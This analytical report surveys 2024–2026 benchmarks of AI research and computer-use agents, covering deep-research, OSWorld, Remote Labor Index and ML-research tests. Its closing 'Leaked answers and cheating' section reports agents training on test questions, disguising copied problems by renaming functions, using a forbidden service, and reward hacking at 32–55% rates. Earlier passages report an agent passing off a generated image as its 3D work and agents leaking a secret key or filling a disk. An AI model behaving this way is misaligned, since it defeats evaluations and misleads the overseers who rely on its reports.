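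When OpenAI introduced the test, people who searched for up to two hours gave up on about 70% of the questions, and the company's deep-research model answered about half correctly. The best models now answer more than 90% correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, the sampling error on such a score is about 1.6 points either way, so the order of these three means little. Teams of agents can score higher. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup, according to R&D World (2026).

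Much smaller models are close behind. Steel's leaderboard lists a score of 84.0% in September 2026 for AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. GPT-5.4 had scored 82.7% in March.

These results also depend on the scaffold and the token limit, which was 10 million per question for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.5, also on Steel's list, scored 78.6% with one method of clearing old material from its context window and 69.0% with another. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, ran its own comparison in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 89.0%, with up to 25 rounds of searching. That is close to Anthropic's figure, so the high scores do not depend on the labs' own testing.

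An agent with web access can find a test's published answers. OpenAI found that the answers to GAIA, an older test of general assistants, had leaked widely online, and it had to block several websites. A more basic limit is that each BrowseComp question specifies exactly what to look for and is guaranteed to have an answer, while someone reviewing a field has neither advantage.

### Grading whole reports

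DeepResearch Bench comes closer to a literature review. It asks for reports on 100 PhD-level questions in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model writes criteria for each question under four headings (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability) and uses them to score both the new report and a reference report. If these scores are *S* and *R*, the result is

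$$100 \times \frac{S}{S+R}$$

A report that the judge rates equal to the reference therefore gets 50, and one rated twice as high gets 67. Google's product generated the reference reports in April 2025. A score of 55 means that the judge rated the new report about 22% higher than an early Google report. It doesn't measure how either report compares with an expert's work.

DeepResearch Bench II grades reports against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from 132 articles by experts. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference. ResearchRubrics has 101 realistic requests and 2,593 criteria that experts wrote themselves, including penalties for certain mistakes.

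Meituan ran its own system and three competing products on all three tests in 2026. The competing products were ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude with Claude Opus 5, and Gemini with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Test | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (50 = equal to the reference) | 55.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench II (% of criteria met) | 47.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 51.4 |
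| ResearchRubrics (weighted % of criteria met) | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.9 | 79.8 |

Meituan had an interest in the outcome, and it does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Automatic judges can also grade the same text differently on a second reading. But noise is unlikely to explain the low scores on DeepResearch Bench II, where all four products missed about half of what the experts' articles contained.

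Results were similar on a newer test, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses trees of related facts built from Wikipedia. It measures how many major branches a report covers (breadth) and how far it follows each one (depth). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report with 80% breadth and 40% depth gets about 57%, less than the ordinary average of 60%. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%.

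These percentages would be easier to interpret with a human baseline. Two experts writing about the same question would choose different facts, and each might meet only some of the criteria drawn from the other's article. A product that meets half the criteria might therefore be much closer to an expert than it looks. Giving the same questions to a second group of experts and grading their reports in the same way would provide the baseline.

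### Wrong citations and unsupported claims

Deep-research products cite their sources so that readers can check them, but sometimes the source does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers to DeepResearch Bench questions. They counted a link as invented if the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. By this measure, OpenAI's 2025 product invented 3.5% of its links and Google's invented 13.3%. Google's product gave an average of 113 links per question, of which about 15 were invented.

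Invented links are fairly easy to fix because a computer can check whether a link works. When Rao and colleagues gave three ordinary search models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%.

It is harder to tell whether a real page supports the claim that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own agent and had a judge model compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

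Some of these failures are probably less serious than they sound. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so many of the failed claims may still be true. Onweller and colleagues also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and some of those sentences may have been the model's own reasoning. The tests ran the models in a simple agent, not in the finished products, which may have more careful checks.

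The most worrying result is that accuracy fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links and topics remained fine. They suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they read too many. If so, giving each section to a separate agent should help, because each agent would read fewer pages.

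Other studies found lower error rates. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in financial reports from their citations. One report stated that the British competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as November 3. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 15% to 20% of claims made by chat assistants that search the web had no support in any page the assistants had cited or retrieved. Those claims were also less accurate than the rest.

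### Reading the machine-learning literature

For the long-document project, a deep-research product could find an existing method for filtering documents and put other teams' reported results in a table. The table would need checking, because a researcher who relied on wrong numbers might choose the wrong method. If each of 20 numbers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 were right. The product would still save time, because checking 20 numbers is much quicker than finding them.

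Correct numbers can also mislead when the experiments behind them differ. One team may have tested a model ten times larger than another's, or used an easier version of the same test. Comparing the results well requires noticing such differences and deciding whether they matter, and general rubrics for reports may not cover this.

Few tests cover literature work in machine learning specifically. In CiteME (2024), the task is to identify the paper whose citation has been removed from a passage in a machine-learning paper. Language models got 4% to 18% right, according to Onweller and colleagues, while people got about 70%. CiteGuard, a 2025 system that searches for papers and checks them, reached 68%, so agents had roughly caught up with people on this narrow task by 2025. Academic reviews require more than identifying citations, and ResearchQA tests some of what else they require. *Deep Research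 as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with criteria taken partly from experts' survey papers.

Researchers at leading AI companies also need to read unpublished work. Many of the most relevant experiments are internal, and their results may exist only in memos, logs and chat messages. Products that search private documents can find some of these results. But reading can't replace an experiment when the existing results conflict or nobody has tried the idea.

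### How much of research this automates

OpenAI argues that synthesizing knowledge is a prerequisite for creating it, which is one reason to see these products as progress toward automated research. Another is that experimenters, like search agents, have to plan a search, notice what is missing and abandon bad leads. There is some evidence that training on search carries over. After Chen and colleagues trained their model on science and finance questions, it also improved on tests outside those fields. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, expects agents to progress gradually from searching to reviewing to original research, working first on the internet, then in simulations and finally in real experiments.

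The opposing argument is that retrieval and synthesis are the easier part of research, because someone else has already produced the evidence. A search agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, but a researcher has to run an experiment to check a new hypothesis, and may not know which experiment would be informative.

The scores support part of this objection. OpenAI's BrowseComp figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within about a point of one another. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing, the same models score 64.6%, 30.0% and 22.4%. The BrowseComp scores are close partly because there is little room left to improve on that test, but the results show that models can be equally good at finding facts and very unequal at scientific computing.

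However, retrieval can also be difficult. On DeepResearch Bench II, Meituan found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini met only 42% to 44% of the criteria about recalling information, compared with 51% to 52% of those about analysis. Scores on BrowseComp exceed 90%, probably because it specifies the fact to find, while a report's author has to decide which facts to include. On ResearchRubrics, ChatGPT met 84% of the requirements that users stated and 70% of those they left implicit, and the other two products had similar gaps. These results are consistent with that explanation, as is the benefit that Meituan got from better planning.

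Deep-research products are excellent at finding something once a person has described it, but weaker at deciding what is worth finding. That decision is a small part of research judgment, and it matters even more when there is no literature to read and someone has to propose a new idea.

Two studies by researchers at Stanford tested how good language models' research ideas are. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write or review ideas. The reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores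 for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their original advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

This is good evidence that an idea's appeal on paper is a poor guide to its value, even when the system proposing it has searched the literature first. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the ideas came from a 2024 model, most were about prompting language models, and 43 projects is a small sample. Each person also tested only one idea, whereas systems that run their own experiments can try many and drop those that fail.

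## Computer-use agents and paid digital work

Coding agents and deep-research products work mainly with text, but many programs can be used only through windows, menus and buttons. A computer-use agent can operate these programs too. In the long-document example, it might open the dashboard that plots the progress of each small model, notice that one curve has gone flat, and look up that run's settings. OSWorld is the best-known test of whether agents can operate ordinary software. The Remote Labor Index is a more demanding test of whether agents can finish freelance projects well enough for a client to accept them.

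### From a screenshot to a click

The model has to respond to each screenshot with an exact action. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models wrote each action as a short piece of code. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks the point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. Other commands type text, press key combinations, drag or scroll. The model can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible.

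So the model has to recognize the right button and locate it precisely. Models in 2024 often clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that hadn't worked, or got stuck when an unexpected window opened. Xie and colleagues also gave some of them an accessibility tree, a text list of the items on the screen with their names, positions and sizes.

When a computer-use agent's click misses a button, it often gets no error message, whereas a failed script usually produces one. The agent has to work out from the next screenshot that, for example, a menu didn't open.

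### How small errors compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability and 100 steps, this is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

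Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a ten-step task, but on a 300-step task the agent would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Real agents don't fit this model well, because most wrong steps don't ruin the task. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage, only 0.1% of its steps ruin the task, and its chance of success is roughly the one in the second row. The steps also aren't independent, since what the agent does next depends on whether it noticed the last mistake.

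Dependence between steps can also make things worse. An agent that opens last year's version of a spreadsheet may perform every later step correctly, but on the wrong data. It also can't take back an email it has sent. The 37% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows how much a long task depends on catching mistakes.

### OSWorld and its successor

OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Linux operating system that use programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Each task starts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset. When the agent stops, a script checks only the final state of the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for instance, the script checks whether any are left in the browser. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes them by recognizing this.

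For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had not used the software before. The students completed 72% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes. The best model in 2024, which worked from the accessibility tree, completed 12%. No model given only screenshots completed more than 6%.

Many of the tasks were faulty. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how XLANG Lab, the group behind the test, spent about two months fixing some 300 problems. Websites had changed their layouts or started blocking automated visitors, and some scripts rejected correct answers. On the repaired version, the best agent of July 2025 scored 61%. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code.

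The repairs explain less than half of this rise. Students completed 72% of the tasks in their original form, so at most 28% could have been impossible before the repairs. Agents are now clearly better than those students on OSWorld, but the tasks are easy and the students were new to the software. Epoch AI reviewed the test and found that the median task needs only six actions, such as clicks or text entries. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so scores around 90% may be close to the most that the test can measure.

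Epoch AI's review also shows that OSWorld is partly a coding test. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely from a command line, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with scripts. For example, a few lines of Python can fill in the blank cells of a spreadsheet.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test in June 2026. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding an employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it. Scripts, with some help from a judge model, check an average of 27 points per task, and agents get partial credit.

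The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, earned 54.8% of the partial credit, and cost about $72 per task. Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. These errors had replaced clicking as the main problem. No model spent more than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, even though the agents left at least four tasks in five unfinished.

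Scores have risen since. Steel lists a best full-completion rate of 32.0%, for the model Muse Spark 1.3, though it warns that its results come from different releases of the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a partial score of 89.3% for that model on part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Partial scores are hard to interpret. An agent with 89% might complete 89% of the tasks and get nothing on the others, or it might miss about a tenth of every task and complete none. In the second case, a company would probably send back work such as an expense claim.

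### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work that professionals had already done. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, its accompanying files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it. Another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

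The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed 94% of the time. That is reassuring for such an open-ended question, although agreement is easier when nearly all the work is bad.

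Researchers who analysed agents' failures in October 2025 found that 46% of submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Automation rates have since risen quickly, as results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic show.

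| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (best at the time) | 2.5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |

Anthropic published the last three figures when it released Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project out of 240. Fable 5.2's lead is larger than the sampling error on its score, which is about six points either way. The previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

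Better scaffolds account for some of the progress since 2025. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in their makers' own coding agents and added a tool for taking screenshots and clicking. Each agent had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if needed. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for revision. The center found that this review helped, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, partly because it costs more to run.

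People still have to judge the work. The center adjusted an automatic judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it submitted, while its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same skills that the agents lack.

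Success on the index does not fall as projects get longer, so the center chose not to calculate a time horizon from it. This is surprising after *OSWorld 2.0*, where length mattered a great deal. Length probably matters less here because freelance projects differ in so many other ways. In minutes, current models can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

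### How much of this carries over to AI research

A researcher could do most of the long-document project without a mouse, because the document filter, the training program and the commands that start a run are all text. Programs can often download a dashboard's data too, and an agent that reads the numbers directly will be more accurate than one that estimates them from a picture of a curve. Agents need the screen for tools that don't give programs direct access, such as some websites for booking chips or labeling data. They also need it for visual checks, such as whether the labels on a chart overlap or a demonstration page works.

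Agents already avoid the screen when they can. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and direct connections to programs, though it did worse when a requirement was visible only on the screen. In the original Remote Labor Index tests, GPT-5 completed about four projects from a command line and two through a computer-use scaffold. Those numbers are too small to show which method is better. Still, weak screen skills would probably slow AI research less than they would slow design or office work.

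The other failures on *OSWorld 2.0* matter more for research. An agent that misses an email about an expense claim could also miss a colleague's message that half the chips are no longer available. Some agents caused damage while making progress. One uploaded a project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and ended up filling the disk. On a shared cluster, a full disk can stop other researchers' training runs.

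The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to long research projects than a test of clicking, because the agent has to turn a request into a complete piece of work without a test it can use to check whether it has succeeded. It has to notice if a file is missing or two parts contradict each other. Most of the subject matter is far from AI research, however, so an agent can fail at architecture or animation for reasons that would never come up in a training experiment. The successes in 2025 included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to what researchers do. The index leaves out back-end software, the code that runs behind a website or app, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser.

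Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests agents on 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, suggests a similar level of ability. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only about a third of the tasks in that test's public set call mainly for graphical software, so agents also fail many long tasks that make little use of it.

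In freelance projects, the client has also already made the hardest decisions, including what to make, and the brief and files contain everything that the professional needed. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working in a team or talking with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports this argument with a test on less self-contained work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

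An agent that succeeds 41% of the time can still be very useful if someone can quickly tell which results are good. Judges for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11 minutes to judge work that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours, but they could compare it with the professional's version. A research manager has no such reference for a new experiment, and the only way to check a surprising result may be to run the experiment again.

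## Machine-learning research tasks scored against experts

A computer can score much of the work in machine learning, because the product is often a model or a program with a measurable result, such as its accuracy on new examples or its running time. Testers can therefore compare an agent's score directly with an expert's.

Hiring experts to do the same tasks as agents is expensive, so most tests compare agents with work that people have already done: entries on a competition's leaderboard, the results in a published paper, or a model that a company has trained. Those people seldom worked under the same conditions as the agent. They may have had months instead of hours, or a broader goal.

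### RE-Bench and the effect of time

METR's RE-Bench (2024) directly compares AI agents with human experts in seven research-engineering environments. Each has starting code, a goal such as making a program run faster, and a script that scores both people and agents. Few groups have copied the approach, partly because of the hardware it requires. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists RE-Bench as taking 8 to 32 hours and 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips.

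In 2024, agents outscored human experts when each side had two hours for a task, but the experts led when both had longer. The two-hour results alone would therefore make agents look like the better researchers. People probably start slowly on unfamiliar code but later gain more than agents do from the results of earlier experiments.

METR later used the seven tasks to calculate time horizons. The best models now have horizons of about a work week, so people have probably lost the lead they had at eight hours, at least on tasks like these. That doesn't settle whether agents have learned to use extra time well, but several later tests provide evidence on this.

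### Kaggle competitions and published papers

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organizations post a dataset and a measure of success, and contestants compete to build the best model. An agent earns a medal if it would have placed high enough on the human contestants' leaderboard. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2025, agents with advanced scaffolds had earned medals in up to 47% of the competitions. An online digest, *AI Research Highlights*, lists a later score of 56.44% for a system called ML-Master 2.0, but it gives few details, so the figure is only a rough indication of current performance.

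Some researchers instead use the Beat Ratio, the share of human contestants that the agent outperforms. Both measures depend on who entered the competition. Kaggle attracts beginners as well as professionals, so an agent that beats 60% of the field has not necessarily matched an expert. Contestants also usually had weeks or months, while agents typically get 24 hours. Because the competitions are over, the models' training data may include descriptions of good solutions.

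Machine-learning agents normally write a candidate program, train a model with it and check the score. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes FOREAGENT, an agent that replaces many of these slow training runs with a language model's predictions of their results. On five scientific tasks from MLE-bench, FOREAGENT explored 3.2 times as many candidates in a sixth of the time, and its Beat Ratio improved by 6%. This gives some idea of how routine these tasks have become for language models, since prediction would be much less useful if the model often predicted the results wrongly.

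PaperBench (2025) asks agents to replicate published AI papers. Its subject matter is closer to research, and it tests whether an agent can turn a written description into working experiments. But the paper supplies the question, the method and the expected result, so a successful replication shows that the agent can build and run experiments when it already knows what success looks like. The test is also expensive. Garikaparthi and colleagues list its cost as about $466, compared with $10 to $20 for their own.

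### Training a small model

PostTrainBench, designed by Rank and colleagues, gives agents a more open-ended task. A newly trained language model, called a base model, mostly continues whatever text it gets. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. In the test, an agent gets a small base model with at most 4 billion parameters, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to make the model score as high as possible on one benchmark. The agent gets no starting code or training data and chooses its own method.

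There are four base models and seven benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and medical advice, so each agent faces 28 tasks. The human reference is the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained. Rank and colleagues combine the benchmarks in a weighted average. If the official models score *s*(official) on a benchmark and the base models score *s*(base), the benchmark's weight is proportional to

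$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

This gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training helped less. One point on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly.

In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems, and searched the web for training data. It then wrote a filter to remove any HumanEval problems from that data and started training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, replaced a missing file and got a model that solved 29% of the problems. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37%. The run took 9 hours and 20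 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use.

An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few hundred examples before starting a run that needed more than fourteen hours. But the agent recovered from the mistake without help, and every step was ordinary post-training work.

The next table gives overall scores. Scores up to Claude Opus 4.6 are from Rank and colleagues' March 2026 paper. The later ones are official results from version 1.1, as listed in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

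| Agent's model or reference | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (version 1.1) | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (version 1.1) | 28.6 |
| Kimi K3 (version 1.1) | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (version 1.1) | 33.8 |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 |

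Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, and Opus 4.8 closed 60%. Progress was fast, but the early gains were less impressive than they look, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%, higher than Opus 4.5 achieved by training them. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would take distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), reinforcement learning or new methods.

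That forecast seems to have held up. When Gao and colleagues ran several agents themselves, with added workflow instructions and a weaker chip, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 36.4%. It used distillation in ten of its runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow distillation from another model that runs on the same machine, but Gao and colleagues point out that the technique is well known and fairly simple.

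Their main experiment suggests that most of the skill behind these scores is practical know-how. They collected 324 good sessions in which stronger agents post-trained models on other tasks, and used them to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 got in the same setup. It had learned, for instance, to check that the trained model can end an answer, to look at failed cases before changing the recipe, and to choose better datasets. If a model can learn this from a few hundred examples, post-training of this kind should be cheap to automate, and a respectable score does not require much originality.

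Agents have beaten the official models in a few cases. Gemma-3-4B reached 89% on BFCL after an agent trained it, compared with 67% for Google's version, and SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, but Google wanted a model that could chat, write and reason in many languages, while the agent trained for only one benchmark. An engineer with the same narrow goal might have beaten Google too. Rank and colleagues also count Gemma's 33% on GPQA, a science test, as a win over the official 31%. With 448 questions, the sampling error on such a score is about four points either way, so the two-point difference could be luck.

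Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the overall score as reflecting broad post-training competence. That description fits the agent, which has to succeed with several models and subjects, but not the models it produces, since each is trained for a single benchmark. Agents in this test never have to make one model good at everything at once, which is harder because training that improves one ability can damage another.

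### Reinventing a paper's contribution

In other tests, agents have to come up with their own method. Test designers usually take a recent paper's code, delete the new method and keep everything else, so that the agent starts where the original researchers started.

ResearchGym does this with five papers that won distinctions at 2025 conferences. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers, used a language model and simple filters to cut them to 90, and chose the final five by hand. Each agent gets the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison in the paper. To check that the setup was fair, the researchers restored each deleted method and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the published results. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the new method on a different dataset or in a different setting. A run takes 12 to 24 hours on one GPU.

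An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and improved on the older methods in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, though, it also beat the paper's own method, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents were impatient, held on to weak hypotheses too confidently, and struggled to keep track of several experiments at once. Many of the failures therefore came more from poor project management than from a lack of ideas. The *AstaBench update* (2026) from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, reports that on a broader test of scientific work, an agent could get 60% to 70% of the steps right and still not finish the task.

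*When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods designed by agents with the best published results on six established problems. Agents matched or beat the human result in 10 of 72 attempts, but their performance varied widely by problem. Eight of the ten successes were in recognizing emotions in short texts. On a forecasting problem, even the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than that of the best human method.

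Newer models do better on a similar test with more tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) has 48 tasks across 13 areas of computer science. Each task removes a paper's contribution from its code and uses the deleted code as the standard to meet. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, and none of the other 11 agents passed half. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent had one run per task, so the 58% has a sampling error of about 14 points. It is still far above one success in 15, but the two results don't establish a trend because the tasks are different and many are not about machine learning.

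In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents had eight H200 chips and 12 hours to improve existing models on 25 scientific problems. They mostly applied the same standard engineering techniques to every problem and rarely tried anything specific to the science. On the seven short, single-GPU tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026), agents did better in familiar areas such as classifying text than in rarer ones such as learning from graphs. The paper suggests that they rely on patterns memorized in training. Human researchers also reuse standard techniques most of the time, often rightly, though papers that win prizes usually win for the parts that are not standard.

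FML-Bench covers some of the same topics, with realistic research code for problems such as privacy, robustness and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of its tasks and measured how much each agent improved the result. This measure is good for ranking research agents against one another, but it gives little information about how they compare with an expert.

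### Suites inside AI companies

AI companies run their own tests, partly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Some, including OpenAI's, use real problems from the company's research whose solutions have never been online. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher on OpenAI's suite than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

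Anthropic described its own suites as near saturation in 2026, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. This is a problem for safety decisions because a company's rule to add safeguards once a model passes a certain test is no longer useful when every new model passes. The company then has to rely on less precise evidence, such as its staff's opinions of the model, and make harder tests. A task that would take an expert a month also takes longer to build and check than one that would take a day.

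Saturation means that the model can do nearly everything the company managed to turn into a scored task, not that it can do everything a researcher does.

### Leaked answers and cheating

One way a test's answers can leak is through the training data of the agent's model, which is a concern with old Kaggle competitions. ResearchGym uses papers from 2025 because they were probably not in the training data of models at the time. This protection is temporary, since a model trained in late 2026 may well have been trained on those papers and their code.

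The agent can also use the answers during the test. In PostTrainBench, it can train its model on the benchmark's own questions, which the rules forbid. Rank and colleagues had a judge model inspect every run, and it flagged contamination 23 times among the agents they added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorize them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to notice.

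The agent may sometimes have trained on test questions without realizing it. The BFCL dataset has a section labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The same model produced the 89% on BFCL described above. If the judge caught every such run, the 89% should not reflect training on test questions, because a run that is caught gets only the base model's score.

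In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service to generate data. The instruction had probably dropped out of its context window by then. This kind of failure gets more likely as tasks get longer, and a scaffold that repeats the rules could prevent it.

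Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in the March results and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That could be true, but their results are weak evidence for it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The amount of cheating also depends on the scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on tasks that involve speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on a GPU. Their simplest research agent cheated at a rate of 55%, compared with 39% for one their company had developed over two years and 32% for one found by an automated search for better agents. Even the lowest rate would make a raw score close to meaningless. The usual defense is to show the agent one score while it works and use a separate, private score for the result. This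 catches improvements that don't carry over to new data, but not an agent that has found the private answers.

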